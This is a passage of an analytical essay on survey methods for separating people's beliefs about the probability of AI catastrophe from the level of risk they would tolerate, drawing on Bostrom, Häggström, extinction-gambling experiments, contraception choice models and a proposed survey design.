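Some philosophers would find a 1% threshold far too cautious. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom considers when to build AI that far surpasses human abilities, from the point of view of people alive today. He compares developing it to a risky but necessary operation on everyone now living, all of whom will otherwise die of old age or something else. If AI could cure ageing, many of them would die waiting for it to be perfectly safe.

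The threshold formula shows how high a risk this reasoning can justify. Suppose that only years of life matter and that someone expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence. If superintelligence would extend that to 1,000 years, they should accept any risk of death below 1 − 40/1,000, or 96%. Even if it added 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. (Both examples are illustrations, not Bostrom's figures.) Half of the Australians rejected a 1% risk in exchange for 20 extra years of life and a solution to climate change.

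The highest acceptable risk depends on whose lives count. Häggström cites Bostrom's own earlier estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If each lived 80 years, extinction would prevent about 800,000 trillion years of life. Giving everyone now alive another 960 years would add nearly 8 trillion. If future people could still have safe superintelligence after a delay, only people alive now would gain from hurrying. Counting future people then lowers the highest acceptable risk from 96% to around 1 in 100,000, without changing how likely anyone thinks extinction is.

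Häggström objected to Bostrom's argument in a post on his site, and wrote that the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares. A reader replied that a 95% risk sounded extreme, but that they would accept 1% and seriously consider 20%. Häggström answered that ordinary people would dismiss this kind of calculation as crazy, and that someone should at least ask their permission first. He also argued that counting only existing people leads to bizarre conclusions in other cases, and that expecting a risk as low as 1%, or even 20%, was wishful thinking under present conditions.

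Only the last of these objections is about p. If both agreed that the risk was exactly 1%, the reader would still want to go ahead, and Häggström would still say that most people would refuse and that nobody had asked them. Better evidence about AI safety could not settle that disagreement. The reader suggested a study of what people would accept, and Häggström admitted that his evidence was anecdotal. The Australian survey partly supports him, since half refused a 1% risk, although the benefits it offered were much smaller than a 1,000-year life.

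Even with p fixed, some of their disagreement may be about facts. The reader thought that without superintelligence humanity would very likely die out within 1,000 years or end up in a dictatorship. Someone who expects this has less to lose by taking the risk, so their threshold is higher, even if they fear extinction as much as Häggström does. A survey that asks for p* should also ask what people expect to happen without superintelligence.

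### Thresholds of zero

Some people reject the question itself. One commenter on the forum poll argued that asking for an acceptable P(doom) amounts to asking what share of the world's population you are willing to kill on average. A 0.01% risk of extinction means about 800,000 expected deaths. The commenter held that no amount of space travel, leisure or immortality entitles anyone to impose that on others. On this view, any answer above zero is monstrous, so Ana's 2% is little better than Ben's 20%.

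The poll's author replied that refusing to build AGI also has victims, including people it could have saved from poverty, and that AGI might prevent other catastrophes. If it lowered the chance of a deadly engineered pandemic by more than 0.01 percentage points, building it would reduce the total risk of extinction. The author also asked whether the objection was really to one person or company deciding alone, and whether a United Nations vote would make a difference.

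A threshold of zero, taken literally, would forbid almost everything. Häggström points out that crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War. He considers a risk of 10⁻³⁰ too small to worry about, but a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would mean 8,000 expected deaths for a single product. He takes that number seriously but does not say it makes the risk impermissible, because decision theorists still disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

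This reply addresses a literal answer of zero better than it addresses the moral objection to imposing a risk without consent. In Häggström's version of the drawbridge story, a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge can ask the passengers first, and they refuse. AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. Giving every person a veto would stop nearly all large projects, so Häggström argues instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. A person who agrees with him might reject a 0.1% risk imposed by a company but accept a 1% risk after a fair vote, because their threshold depends on who decides as well as on what they stand to gain.

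Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that everyone who answers "zero" is extremely averse to risk. The table lists follow-up questions that could distinguish between the possible reasons for that answer.

| Reason for answering zero | Follow-up question |
|---|---|
| AI offers this person nothing they want | Would you want it if it were completely safe? |
| Nobody has the right to impose the risk | Would you accept it if most people voted for it? |
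| "Zero" means "extremely small" | Would you accept one in a million, or one in a billion? |
| They don't believe the risk would stay low | What do you think the real risk would be? |
| They refuse any added risk on principle | Would you still refuse if AI prevented a larger risk? |

Someone who doesn't believe the risk would stay low is really reporting a high p. Someone who means "extremely small" may not have written a number that small, because people tend to enter whole numbers in a percentage box. The answer format may affect thresholds as much as reported probabilities, so a survey should ask for both in the same format.

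## Experiments that tell people the probability

Many people would struggle to name the highest risk they would accept. A researcher can make the task easier by stating a risk and asking whether they would accept it. If everyone is told the same probability and believes it, p is the same for everyone, so people who answer differently must have different thresholds (p*).

Researchers can estimate how those thresholds are spread by randomly varying the probability they state. Suppose a survey offers everyone the same benefits from AI but tells a third of respondents that the risk is 1%, a third that it is 5% and a third that it is 20%. Suppose also that 60% accept the 1% risk, 35% accept the 5% risk and 10% accept the 20% risk. Random assignment makes the groups similar, so about 40% of people have a threshold below 1%, 25% have one between 1% and 5%, 25% have one between 5% and 20%, and 10%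 have one of 20% or more. The researchers don't need to ask anyone how likely they think a catastrophe is.

Such thresholds depend on the benefits offered and on whether people give small probabilities too much or too little weight. In prospect theory, a standard psychological model of risky choice, people treat small stated probabilities as if they were larger. Two people could both believe a stated 5% but respond differently because they weight it differently.

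### The odds of gaining jobs

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues ran an experiment about AI at work to try to explain why women are more sceptical of AI than men. They described it in *Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*, and *PNAS Nexus* published the full study as *Explaining women's skepticism toward artificial intelligence*. In November 2023 the team surveyed 3,049 people in the US and Canada through YouGov's online panel. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*.

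To measure general attitudes to risk, the researchers offered a hypothetical choice between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,000. This is a threshold question with a stated probability. Someone who cares only about the average payout has a threshold of 50% and is indifferent between the two. Anyone who prefers the sure $1,000 has a lower threshold, but the question doesn't show how much lower. Someone who would accept a 45% chance of getting nothing gives the same answer as someone who would refuse a 5% chance.

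Women chose the sure money more often. Among people who took the gamble, men and women saw AI as about equally risky, and the gender gap appeared only among those who preferred the sure money. This links the disagreement about AI to a general attitude toward risk. But a rating of whether risks outweigh benefits mixes beliefs with values, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which they told participants the odds.

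Participants read about a company that was considering generative AI. The researchers varied the stated chance that adopting it would create more jobs than it destroyed, from 100% down to 30%. When a net gain in jobs was certain, women supported adoption almost as strongly as men. At 30%, women's support averaged 2.63 on a five-point scale and men's averaged 2.98. Both groups read the same odds, so if they believed them, different forecasts shouldn't explain the gap.

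Magistro told Northeastern Global News, in *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026), that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty". But lowering the odds of a net job gain from 100% to 30% makes the result worse on average as well as less certain. People who especially dislike job losses would therefore lose enthusiasm faster than others, even if uncertainty itself didn't bother them. A scenario with no chance of a net gain could help settle this. It would remove the uncertainty about whether the company gains jobs, so a gap due to uncertainty should close again, while a gap due to a stronger dislike of job losses should be at its widest.

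Women may also have had more at stake. Borwein and colleagues found that women are more exposed to disruption from AI, partly because more of them do clerical and administrative work. A woman in such a job who reads that a company will probably cut staff may imagine losing her own job, and could then object more than an equally risk-averse male engineer.

The stakes were jobs at one company, and people can recover from losing a job. Someone who accepts a 70% chance that a company won't gain jobs might refuse a 1% chance of extinction. So the experiment shows that two groups can respond differently to the same odds, but it can't establish whether women would tolerate less risk of an AI catastrophe than men.

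### A game that can end early

In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) asked participants to choose 100 times between a safe gamble and a risky one. The safe gamble gave a 50% chance of winning 1p. The risky one gave a 47.5% chance of winning 10p and a 5% chance of "extinction", after which the player could earn nothing more. With either gamble, the player otherwise won nothing in that round.

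Participants knew the odds, the prizes and the number of rounds, and had 20 practice rounds before playing for a real bonus. When extinction occurred, the piggy bank on the screen turned into a mushroom cloud, and they had to sit through the remaining rounds without earning anything. After people who failed comprehension or attention checks were removed, 157 participants remained, 90 in a "Keep" version and 67 in a "Lose" version.

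| | Keep | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of extinction | Ends future earnings | Ends future earnings and wipes out past ones |
| Strategy with the highest average payout | Safe for 56 rounds, then risky for 44 | Riskier at first, then increasingly safe |
| Survivors under that strategy | 10% | 67% |
| Actual survivors | 23% | 57% |
| Estimated share of risky choices at round 50 | 47% | 10% |

In the Keep version, the safe gamble pays 0.5p on average and the risky one pays 4.75p, but the risky one also carries a 5% chance of losing all later earnings. The extra 4.25p equals 5% of 85p, so the best strategy is to take the risky gamble only when the player expects to earn less than 85p in later rounds. With good play, that becomes true when 44 rounds remain.

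The same reasoning gives a tolerance threshold for each round, calculated from the game's payoffs. If the later rounds keep their 5% risk, a player who wants only to maximise average winnings should accept an extinction risk of up to about 4% in the first round and up to 90% in the last. The player's values and attitude to risk stay the same, but the player has less future to lose in each successive round. A 20-year-old and an 80-year-old could give different answers about AI for the same reason.

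In the Lose version, players also risk their past winnings. A player who starts with three 10p prizes has more to lose than one who starts with three blanks, so should become cautious sooner. Someone who had to fix the number of risky choices in advance would do best with eight or nine. That plan earns about 57p on average, only 7p more than never taking the risky gamble.

Participants took far fewer risks when extinction would cost them everything, so they noticed the difference between the versions. More of them survived the Keep version than would be expected if they had followed the best strategy, which Maier and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. In the Lose version, chance could explain the difference between 57% and 67%.

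But some of the apparent caution in the Keep version may be poor planning. At round 50, when the best strategy is still to play safe every time, players chose the risky gamble nearly half the time. They took risks too early and, given the high survival rate, must have taken too few later. People who simply disliked risk would have had no reason to gamble early, when they had the most to lose. Even when people know the probability, their choices can reflect mistakes as well as preferences.

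How people respond to a risk may also depend on whether the alternative is risky too. Maier and colleagues discuss a 2018 experiment by Perfors and Van Dam, in which a rare disaster wiped out a player's earnings but let them continue. Participants generally chose the less risky of two gambles when only the riskier one could cause the disaster, and the riskier gamble when both could, even when these choices didn't benefit them. People might therefore be more willing to accept fast AI in a survey that compares a 10% risk from fast AI with a 2% risk from slow AI than in one that compares 8% with zero, although speed adds 8 percentage points in both.

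### Paying to reduce the risk

*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes a follow-up in which players could spend some of their earnings on safety. The chance of extinction varied between 2.5%, 5% and 10% over 100 rounds, and extinction wiped out all past and future earnings. Each payment of a small fixed sum halved the risk for that round, and players could pay more than once.

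The first payment removes 5 percentage points of risk when the risk is 10%, but only 1.25 points when it is 2.5%. Suppose each payment costs 2% of everything the player stands to lose. A player who wants the highest average winnings should then pay twice at 10%, once at 5% and not at all at 2.5%. (The 2% is an invented figure.)

Participants spent too much on small risks and too little on large ones, and went extinct more often than they would have under the best strategy. The same person might therefore seem cautious in a survey that states a 2.5% risk and reckless in one that states 10%, even though their values are the same. Researchers who want to estimate a threshold should ask each person about several probabilities and check whether the answers are consistent.

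### What a lost bonus can show about extinction

Extinction in these games costs players very little. Even with the best strategy, a player in the Keep version can expect to win only about £1.13. Losing that hardly affects anyone's wealth, so the game can't measure the kind of risk aversion in Jones's model, where each extra dollar matters less as people become much richer. Players also risk only their own money, so someone who believes that nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives can play without objecting.

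The games are better evidence of how people reason about a loss that ends all later opportunities. They show whether players consider how much future remains, and whether they notice when a disaster would also destroy what they already have. Which version is closer to human extinction depends partly on a person's values. Extinction resembles the Keep version in that it can't undo the good lives people have already lived. But someone who thinks humanity's achievements matter only if they last might find the Lose version closer.

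### A seven-country experiment without probabilities

Another approach is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects their choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one on AI regulation with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Respondents compared nine pairs of proposals, three pairs each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to protect safety or promote innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

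Proposals aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two features. Both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs, which reduces the gap. When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people must have chosen safety about 61% of the time. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, while in China it was too small to rule out chance.

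None of the features included a probability of harm. Before each set of choices, respondents read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in that field, but they had to decide for themselves how likely the harms were and how much a proposal would reduce them. People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly. The 61% therefore reflects both p and p*, much like an ordinary poll result.

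The same type of experiment could state each option's chance of catastrophe and the number of years AI would add to the average life. Suppose each percentage point of risk reduced support for an option by 6 points, and each extra year of life raised it by 2. People's trade-off rate would then be three extra years of life for each percentage point of risk. This calculation assumes that respondents answered as though the stated risk were true.

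### Respondents who change the number

The main weakness of stating a probability is scenario adjustment: respondents may answer based on their own estimate instead of the stated one. In a hypothetical case, Hugo and Ines would both accept a risk of catastrophe from AI of up to 2%. A survey tells them to suppose the risk is 5%. Ines takes the number as given and rejects the risk. Hugo thinks 5% is absurd, answers as though the risk were 0.5%, and accepts it.

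An analyst who trusts the stated number concludes that Hugo's threshold is at least 5%, but his threshold is 2%, the same as Ines's. The analyst has mistaken a difference in belief for a difference in values.

The error also affects trade-off rates. If every respondent in the imagined conjoint experiment treated the stated risks as a tenth of their size, they would be accepting only a tenth of a percentage point of risk in exchange for three extra years of life. Their true trade-off rate would be 30 years per point, not three, so the analyst would overstate the public's willingness to accept risk by a factor of ten.

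People may also adjust the stated probability upward. A person who thinks catastrophe is very likely might be told the risk is 1%, answer as though it were 20%, and refuse. The analyst would wrongly conclude that this person's threshold is below 1%. If optimists lower the stated risk and pessimists raise it, optimists will look more tolerant of risk than pessimists, even if they all have the same threshold.

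### Detecting and correcting the problem

In *Scenario Adjustment in Stated Preference Research*, the economists Cameron, DeShazo and Johnson (2009) used an existing survey of how much people would pay for programmes that reduce their risk of illness. Researchers already knew that some respondents reject a scenario outright, for instance because they don't believe the programme could work. Cameron and colleagues studied a subtler problem, that people may accept the scenario in general but assume their own case would be different.

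The study looked at when an illness would begin. A woman who reads that a disease would begin in 20 years might think of her family history and expect it in five. She would probably pay more for protection than someone who accepted the 20 years. An analyst who didn't know that she expected the disease sooner would think she valued a distant benefit unusually highly.

Cameron and colleagues detected such changes by asking follow-up questions and comparing what each respondent had assumed with what the survey had described. They included the difference in their statistical model of willingness to pay. A model like this can estimate how much people would have paid if they had accepted the scenario as written.

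A survey about AI could use the same method for the probability itself, by asking people afterwards what risk they had in mind when they answered. If Hugo reports 0.5%, the analyst can replace the false conclusion that his threshold is at least 5% with the true but weaker conclusion that it is at least 0.5%. With enough respondents, the analyst could also relate people's choices to their own probabilities instead of the one the survey stated.

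The follow-up answers can also be wrong. A person who has just accepted a gamble with human survival may report a low probability to make the choice look reasonable. Asking for the probability first avoids that, but it may remind people of what they believe and make them less willing to suppose a different probability. Researchers could randomly vary the order of the questions to see how much it affects the answers.

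People may also move only partway to the stated probability. In *Risk Perception, Learning and Willingness to Pay to Reduce Heart Disease Risk*, participants who received information about the risk generally revised their estimates in line with Bayes' rule, combining the information with their earlier beliefs. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is 0.1% and gives equal weight to a stated 5% would answer as though the risk were about 2.5%. That is a sensible response to evidence, but respondents are meant to suppose that the risk is 5%, whatever they think of the evidence.

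Varying the stated probability is a further check on whether people use it. If almost as many people accept a 20% risk as a 1% risk, they may be ignoring the number, or their thresholds may lie outside that range. In the experiment by Borwein and colleagues, support for adopting AI fell as the odds of a job gain worsened, so participants paid some attention to the odds. Attitudes to regulation are harder to interpret. ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* reports that women's support for regulation responded to the odds but men's barely changed. The men may have held firm views about government, or they may have ignored the odds and relied on their own beliefs about AI.

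Women in that study were also 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what AI's benefits were, so they may have found the promised job gains less believable. If they had discounted every promise, though, there should also have been a gender gap when the stated probability was 100%. There wasn't one, which is some evidence against general disbelief, but women may have doubted a guaranteed gain less than one with a 30% chance.

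## Surveys that combine people's own probabilities with trade-off choices

Surveys that give respondents a probability run into problems when respondents don't believe it. Joint elicitation avoids this by asking people for their own probability, then asking them to choose between options that trade benefits against risk. Economists have combined people's own probabilities with their choices in studies of food and contraceptives, and have checked one of the resulting models against an experiment. No study of AI seems to have used the full method yet, though several have used parts of it.

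### Food and contraceptives

Economists often estimate how much extra shoppers would pay for a food with some attractive feature. Lusk, Schroeder and Tonsor (2014), in *Distinguishing beliefs from preferences in food choice*, point out that most of this work doesn't separate how much shoppers care about health, safety and quality from whether they believe the product is healthier, safer or better. Using three experiments and models of choice, they found that accounting for shoppers' beliefs can substantially change how the results should be interpreted.

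For example, suppose two shoppers would each pay $1 extra for a steak with a certain label. One believes the label means the chance of food poisoning is 1 percentage point lower, so she is paying $1 per point. The other believes it means the chance is 0.1 points lower, so he is paying $10 per point. If both learn that the true figure is 0.1, her premium should fall to 10 cents and his should stay at $1.

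Researchers can also estimate what shoppers believe without asking for percentages. Costanigro and Onozaka (2020), in *A Belief‐Preference Model of Choice for Experience and Credence Goods*, did this in an online food experiment by having people sort products by quality.

Delavande (2008), in *Pill, Patch, or Shot?*, applied the idea to a decision with larger stakes. She interviewed women face to face about the chance of pregnancy, sexually transmitted disease and other outcomes with each method of birth control, and combined their answers with the methods they had chosen. Her random utility model gives each method a score for each woman. To calculate the score, the woman's own probability of each outcome is multiplied by a weight for how much that outcome matters, and the results are added together with a random term for everything the survey missed. The model assumes that each woman picks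 the method with the highest score, and the analyst estimates the weights that best account for the choices.

Effectiveness, protection against disease and a partner's disapproval mattered most. The women's expectations were about right on average but varied a lot. An analyst who assumed every woman held the average belief would therefore have mistaken some differences in belief for differences in preference.

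In the working-paper version, Delavande also asked women what they would pay for a hypothetical contraceptive method that never failed. The median answer was very close to the dollar value of avoiding pregnancy that the model implied. This agreement is encouraging, although the analysis covered only 100 women.

### Checking a model by changing beliefs

*Subjective expectations and demand for contraception* (Miller, de Paula and Valente, 2025) used a similar model in a larger study of 584 women in southern Mozambique. None of the women wanted a child within the next two years, yet 30% used no contraception. They gave probabilities by showing the interviewer a number of dried beans out of 20. They practised on familiar events, such as going to the market within two days or two weeks, and then gave probabilities for many outcomes under each method they knew of and under no method.

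On average, respondents put the one-year chance of pregnancy with a contraceptive implant at 25%, when the real figure is about 1% or less. Correcting this error would hardly change what they did, because their beliefs about effectiveness had little effect on which method they chose. Their average estimate of the risk without contraception was much more accurate, at 78% against a reference figure of 85%, yet correcting the underestimates would noticeably change what they did.

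| Change in the model | Estimated rise in contraceptive use |
|---|---|
| Correct underestimates of the risk without contraception | 2.7 points |
| Remove all costs, waiting times and doubts about supply | 1.1 points |
| Eliminate side effects | 0.3 points |
| Make women certain that their partners would approve | 7.5 points |

The size of a disagreement about probabilities therefore doesn't show how much it affects decisions. Two groups might likewise differ a hundredfold over the chance of AI catastrophe and still disagree about policy mainly because they trust different institutions.

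Miller and colleagues then tested the model by telling some of the women that 17 out of 20 sexually active women who use no contraception become pregnant within a year. Among women who had estimated their own risk to be lower, the average estimate rose by 23.5 percentage points and the share intending to use contraception rose by 4.4 points. For a change in belief of that size, the model predicted a rise of 4.8 points. The comparison is imperfect because the model describes actual use and the experiment measured intentions. But if the model's estimate of the weight women gave to the risk had been badly wrong, the two figures would probably have been further apart.

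### Trading jobs for lives

The contraception studies recorded one real choice per woman, which is too little to estimate each woman's weights separately. Researchers can learn more about individuals by giving each person many hypothetical choices. *Moral preferences over health-wealth trade-offs* (Filippin and Mantovani, 2025) reports a December 2021 survey that did this with 2,490 people in Italy, the UK and the US. Each person made 25 choices between two pandemic scenarios for their country, one with fewer deaths and the other with fewer lost jobs. Saving one life meant losing 0.25, 5, 10, 20 or 100 jobs, and each of these ratios appeared five times.

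When a life cost a quarter of a job, people chose fewer deaths 92% of the time. At 100 jobs the figure was 40%. The point at which a person switches from saving lives to saving jobs gives a rough trade-off rate, and a model can combine all the choices into a more precise one. In the model that Filippin and Mantovani used, the number of lost jobs that people would accept to save one life is

((1 − α) / α) × ((Fmax − F) / (Jmax − J))^(ρ − 1).

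F is the number of deaths and J the number of lost jobs, while Fmax and Jmax are fixed numbers larger than any in the survey. The weight on jobs is α (alpha), and ρ (rho) controls how the rate changes as things get worse. If ρ were 1, the rate would be constant. The estimates were 0.05 for α and 1.21 for ρ. The first part of the formula is therefore 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 jobs per life, and the second part adjusts it. The rate averaged 14.8 across the scenarios and was lower where many people would die in any case.

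A trade-off rate for AI might also depend on how much risk a person already expects. Someone who expects a 30% risk of catastrophe whatever happens may mind an extra percentage point less than someone who expects almost none.

About a quarter of participants chose fewer deaths every time. Some of them may refuse to trade a life for any number of jobs, while others might have switched at 150 jobs per life, which the survey did not offer. The estimates above exclude them. Including everyone raises the weight on deaths from 0.95 to 0.98, which raises the first part of the formula from 19 jobs per life to about 49. A survey on AI should separately report the people who refuse every trade, because a few of them can dominate an average.

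The jobs study shows how to estimate a trade-off rate, but not how to separate it from beliefs. Respondents were given the numbers of deaths and lost jobs as certain and were not asked what they thought a lockdown would achieve. Two people with the same rate could have disagreed about lockdowns because they expected different effects.

### AI surveys that have some of the parts

The closest AI survey seems to be *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). In October 2023, experts and US voters rated the likelihood of 18 large-scale AI risks from 0 to 100%, and their impact from negligible to catastrophic. They then chose whether to pause, slow, maintain or accelerate AI development. These data can show whether people who expect disaster want to slow AI development. But respondents gave each risk a single likelihood, not separate ones for fast and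 slow development, and the survey doesn't seem to have asked what benefits would make the risks worth taking.

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated possible results of AI by how much they expected them and how risky and beneficial they found them. On a scale where negative numbers mean low, "destroys humanity" scored −20 for expectancy and 42 for risk, slightly below the 46 for risk that "knows my secrets" received. The risk ratings seem to mix how bad an outcome is with how likely it is, as does AI researchers' concern about deepfakes. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) also used rating scales, with separate questions about risk to the respondent and to society.

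Other researchers have measured attitudes to risk in general. *Support for AI Development* (2024) found that support for developing AI further rose by 0.2 points for each extra point of willingness to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. This link doesn't show that supporters see a danger and accept it, because answers to such questions must be related to something besides how people handle probabilities. Filippin and Mantovani used a similar question and found that risk-averse people were more likely to choose fewer deaths, even though every outcome in their survey was certain.

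The small forum poll asked for both p and p*, but had only a handful of answers and offered no trade-offs.

### A choice model for AI

The model below applies the same reasoning to AI. Respondents choose between slow development and fast development that brings extra years of healthy life. A person accepts fast development when

b × B − c × r − a + e ≥ 0.

B is the number of extra years on offer. The extra risk, r, is the person's own p under fast development minus their own p under slow development, in percentage points. The weights b and c show how much they care about years of life and about risk, and a is any resistance to fast AI that has nothing to do with catastrophe, such as dislike of the companies involved. All three can differ from person to person. The last term, e, covers slips and passing moods. (The model ignores the fact that the extra years arrive only if there is no catastrophe,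 which makes little difference when p is small.)

Leaving out e and rearranging gives the tolerance threshold for the extra risk:

accept when r ≤ (b × B − a) / c.

The threshold rises as the offer improves. The trade-off rate is c / b, the number of extra years the person requires for each percentage point of risk. Only such ratios are meaningful, because doubling every term in the model would not change any of the choices.

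Suppose a respondent, Jana, puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% under slow development and 5% under fast development, so her r is 4 points. She is offered different numbers of years and accepts fast development only for 25 years or more. Researchers can't tell from this one switching point whether she requires 6.25 years for each point of risk and has no other objection, or requires fewer years per point and also dislikes AI for other reasons.

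The survey therefore includes a second set of offers, in which a safety measure halves whatever extra risk she expects. Jana now accepts offers of 15 years or more. Removing 2 points of risk has lowered her minimum by 10 years, so her trade-off rate is 5 years per point. Her original 4 points account for 20 of the 25 years she first required, and the other 5 years compensate for her other objections. For an offer of 10 years, her threshold is (10 − 5) / 5, or 1 point. She refuses that offer because she believes the extra risk is 4 points, and would accept it if she believed the extra risk was 1 point or less.

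Kofi would switch at the same points as Jana if he thought the extra risk was only 0.4 points but required 50 years for each point. Their choices depend only on c × r, which is 20 years for both of them. Researchers would have to ask for their own probabilities to find that they differ tenfold in both belief and trade-off rate.

The number of years on offer has to vary at random for a similar reason. If a computer picks the number at random, it can't be related to anything the respondents believe. Any effect on their choices must then come from the offer, and the size of that effect shows how much weight they give to years of life. A researcher couldn't learn this by asking people how many extra years they expect from AI and checking whether those who expect more are keener on speed. People who expect large benefits may also expect little danger, or may simply like technology, and the researcher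 couldn't tell which of these explained their support.

Researchers can't assign people's beliefs at random in the same way, so a general dislike of AI could still make the risk seem to matter more than it does. The safety measure helps because it changes the risk while a person's other objections stay the same, and she doesn't have to accept someone else's estimate of it.

### A possible survey

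The following design combines features of the studies above. It is a proposal, and nobody seems to have tried it on AI.

1. Define the catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, would do if the survey added that AI must cause it before 2100. Extinction needs its own set of questions, because people may have a different threshold for it.
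2. Ask for p under fast and slow development, and describe both as policies that governments have chosen. Otherwise people may treat fast progress as a clue about how easy AI is to build. In Mozambique, the smallest answer above zero was one bean, or 5%, which is far too coarse here. Respondents should be able to enter small fractions, and an answer for 2100 that is lower than the answer for 2050 should prompt a second try.
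3. Ask what benefits people expect at each speed, and how likely they are. These answers help to explain support in ordinary polls, where nobody promises respondents a fixed number of extra years.
4. Offer trades with randomly chosen benefits. Some offers leave the person's own risk estimate alone, some halve it and some cut it by nine-tenths. The pandemic survey took people about six minutes on average, including 25 choices, so 20 offers should be manageable.
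5. Ask afterwards what respondents assumed. Some will doubt that the safety measure works or that the extra years would arrive, which is another form of scenario adjustment.
6. Repeat some of the questions. A few repeated offers show how often people contradict themselves, and asking for p again a week later shows how much of the variation in it is random error.

Subtracting one of a person's probabilities from the other also removes any error that adds the same amount to both. Miller and colleagues note that, in the contraception model, if a woman understates her partner's approval by the same amount for every method, the error cancels out when the model compares methods. Similarly, a respondent who overstates both AI risks by 3 percentage points still gives the right difference between them, but one who doubles both risks also doubles the difference.

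The largest remaining weakness is that the choices are hypothetical. Nobody expects a survey answer to decide how fast AI develops, so respondents don't have to live with their choices as a woman picking a contraceptive does. Filippin and Mantovani warn that people may give more weight to deaths in a survey than in a real decision, because it seems the decent thing to say. Their participants responded sensibly to changes in the price of a life, which suggests they were not just trying to look good. Even so, comparisons between people are probably more reliable than the exact number of years anyone requires.

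### Dividing the disagreement

With both p and p* for every respondent, an analyst can estimate how much of the disagreement comes from beliefs and how much from thresholds. One way is to define each person's margin as

margin = log p* − log p,

using logarithms to base 10. A positive margin means that the person accepts, and a margin of 1 means that the threshold is ten times the estimated risk. Ana's margin is 1.3 and Ben's is 0.3.

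Consider an invented data set in which log p has a standard deviation of 1.0 and log p* has one of 0.5. If both follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people have a p within a factor of ten of the typical one, and a threshold within a factor of about three. The correlation between the two is 0.3, so people who see more danger also tend to tolerate more. The variance of the margin, which measures how widely people differ, is

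0.5² + 1.0² − 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.25 + 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.95.

The 0.30 belongs to beliefs and thresholds jointly. Splitting it evenly takes 0.15 from each, leaving 0.85 for beliefs and 0.10 for thresholds, or 89% and 11%. With these shares, if one person's margin is 1 higher than another's, the first person's p is on average about 7.8 times lower and their threshold about 1.3 times higher, a combined factor of ten.

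The result depends on the correlation, even when the two standard deviations stay the same.

| Correlation | Total variance | Beliefs | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.70 (108%) | −0.05 (−8%) |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.85 (89%) | 0.10 (11%) |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 (80%) | 0.25 (20%) |
| −0.3 | 1.55 | 1.15 (74%) | 0.40 (26%) |

With a negative correlation, people who see more danger also tend to tolerate less risk. Differences in beliefs and thresholds then reinforce each other, so the total disagreement grows and thresholds account for a larger share of it. At a correlation of 0.6, the share for thresholds is negative, which means that people with higher thresholds are, on average, less willing to go ahead, because their p is higher by an even larger amount.

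Splitting the shared term evenly is a convention. At a correlation of 0.3, subtracting the whole term from beliefs would leave 0.70 for beliefs and 0.25 for thresholds, raising the thresholds' share from 11% to 26%. Any report of a single percentage should therefore include the correlation and the two standard deviations.

Random error in reported p also affects the split. It makes people's probabilities seem more varied than they are, so it looks like a difference in beliefs here, whereas in the example of Dev and Elif it looked like a difference in values. If 0.3 of the 1.0 variance in log p were error, the true figure for beliefs would be 0.55 instead of 0.85, and their share would fall from 89% to 85%.

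A policymaker may care more about how support would change if everyone had the same threshold or the same belief about the risk. Suppose that in the same invented population the median p is 1%, the median threshold is 0.2%, and the logarithm of each follows a bell curve. About 24% of people accept the risk. If everyone had the median threshold but kept their own p, 24% would still accept. If everyone kept their own threshold but believed the risk was 1%, support would fall to 8%, and if they all believed it was 0.1%, support would rise to 73%. Most supporters in this population are optimists like Ana, and their support depends on what they believe about the risk.

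These figures take the new belief as given. Koşar and O'Dea (2022), in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, point out that a model must assume beliefs stay as they are unless it also describes how people form them. A joint survey can therefore estimate what would happen if everyone's p became 1%, but not whether a particular report on AI safety would cause that change.

### Answers of zero

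The margin is undefined for anyone who gives zero as their p or their threshold, because zero has no logarithm. Rethink Priorities estimates that about 13% of US adults would give a p of exactly zero for extinction, which is too many to ignore.

Analysts often replace zeros with a small number, but the choice of number can determine the result. Suppose a tenth of respondents say that p is zero, while log p for the rest centres on 1% with a standard deviation of 1.0. The variance of log p is 0.99 if the analyst replaces each zero with 0.1%, 2.34 with one in a million, and 5.31 with one in a billion. Beliefs could therefore seem to explain far more of the disagreement just because the analyst chose a smaller number. Leaving out respondents who answer zero is no better, since it removes some of the strongest optimists and the firmest opponents.

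A follow-up question that offers "less than one in a million" and "less than one in a billion" would turn some zeros into usable answers. For the rest, the analyst can count who accepts instead of using logarithms, as in the calculation of how support would change. Someone with a p of zero accepts at any threshold above zero, and someone with a threshold of zero refuses at any p above zero. The only unclear case is a person who gives zero for both. Under the formula they count as accepting, because zero is not more than zero, but a survey should ask them directly.

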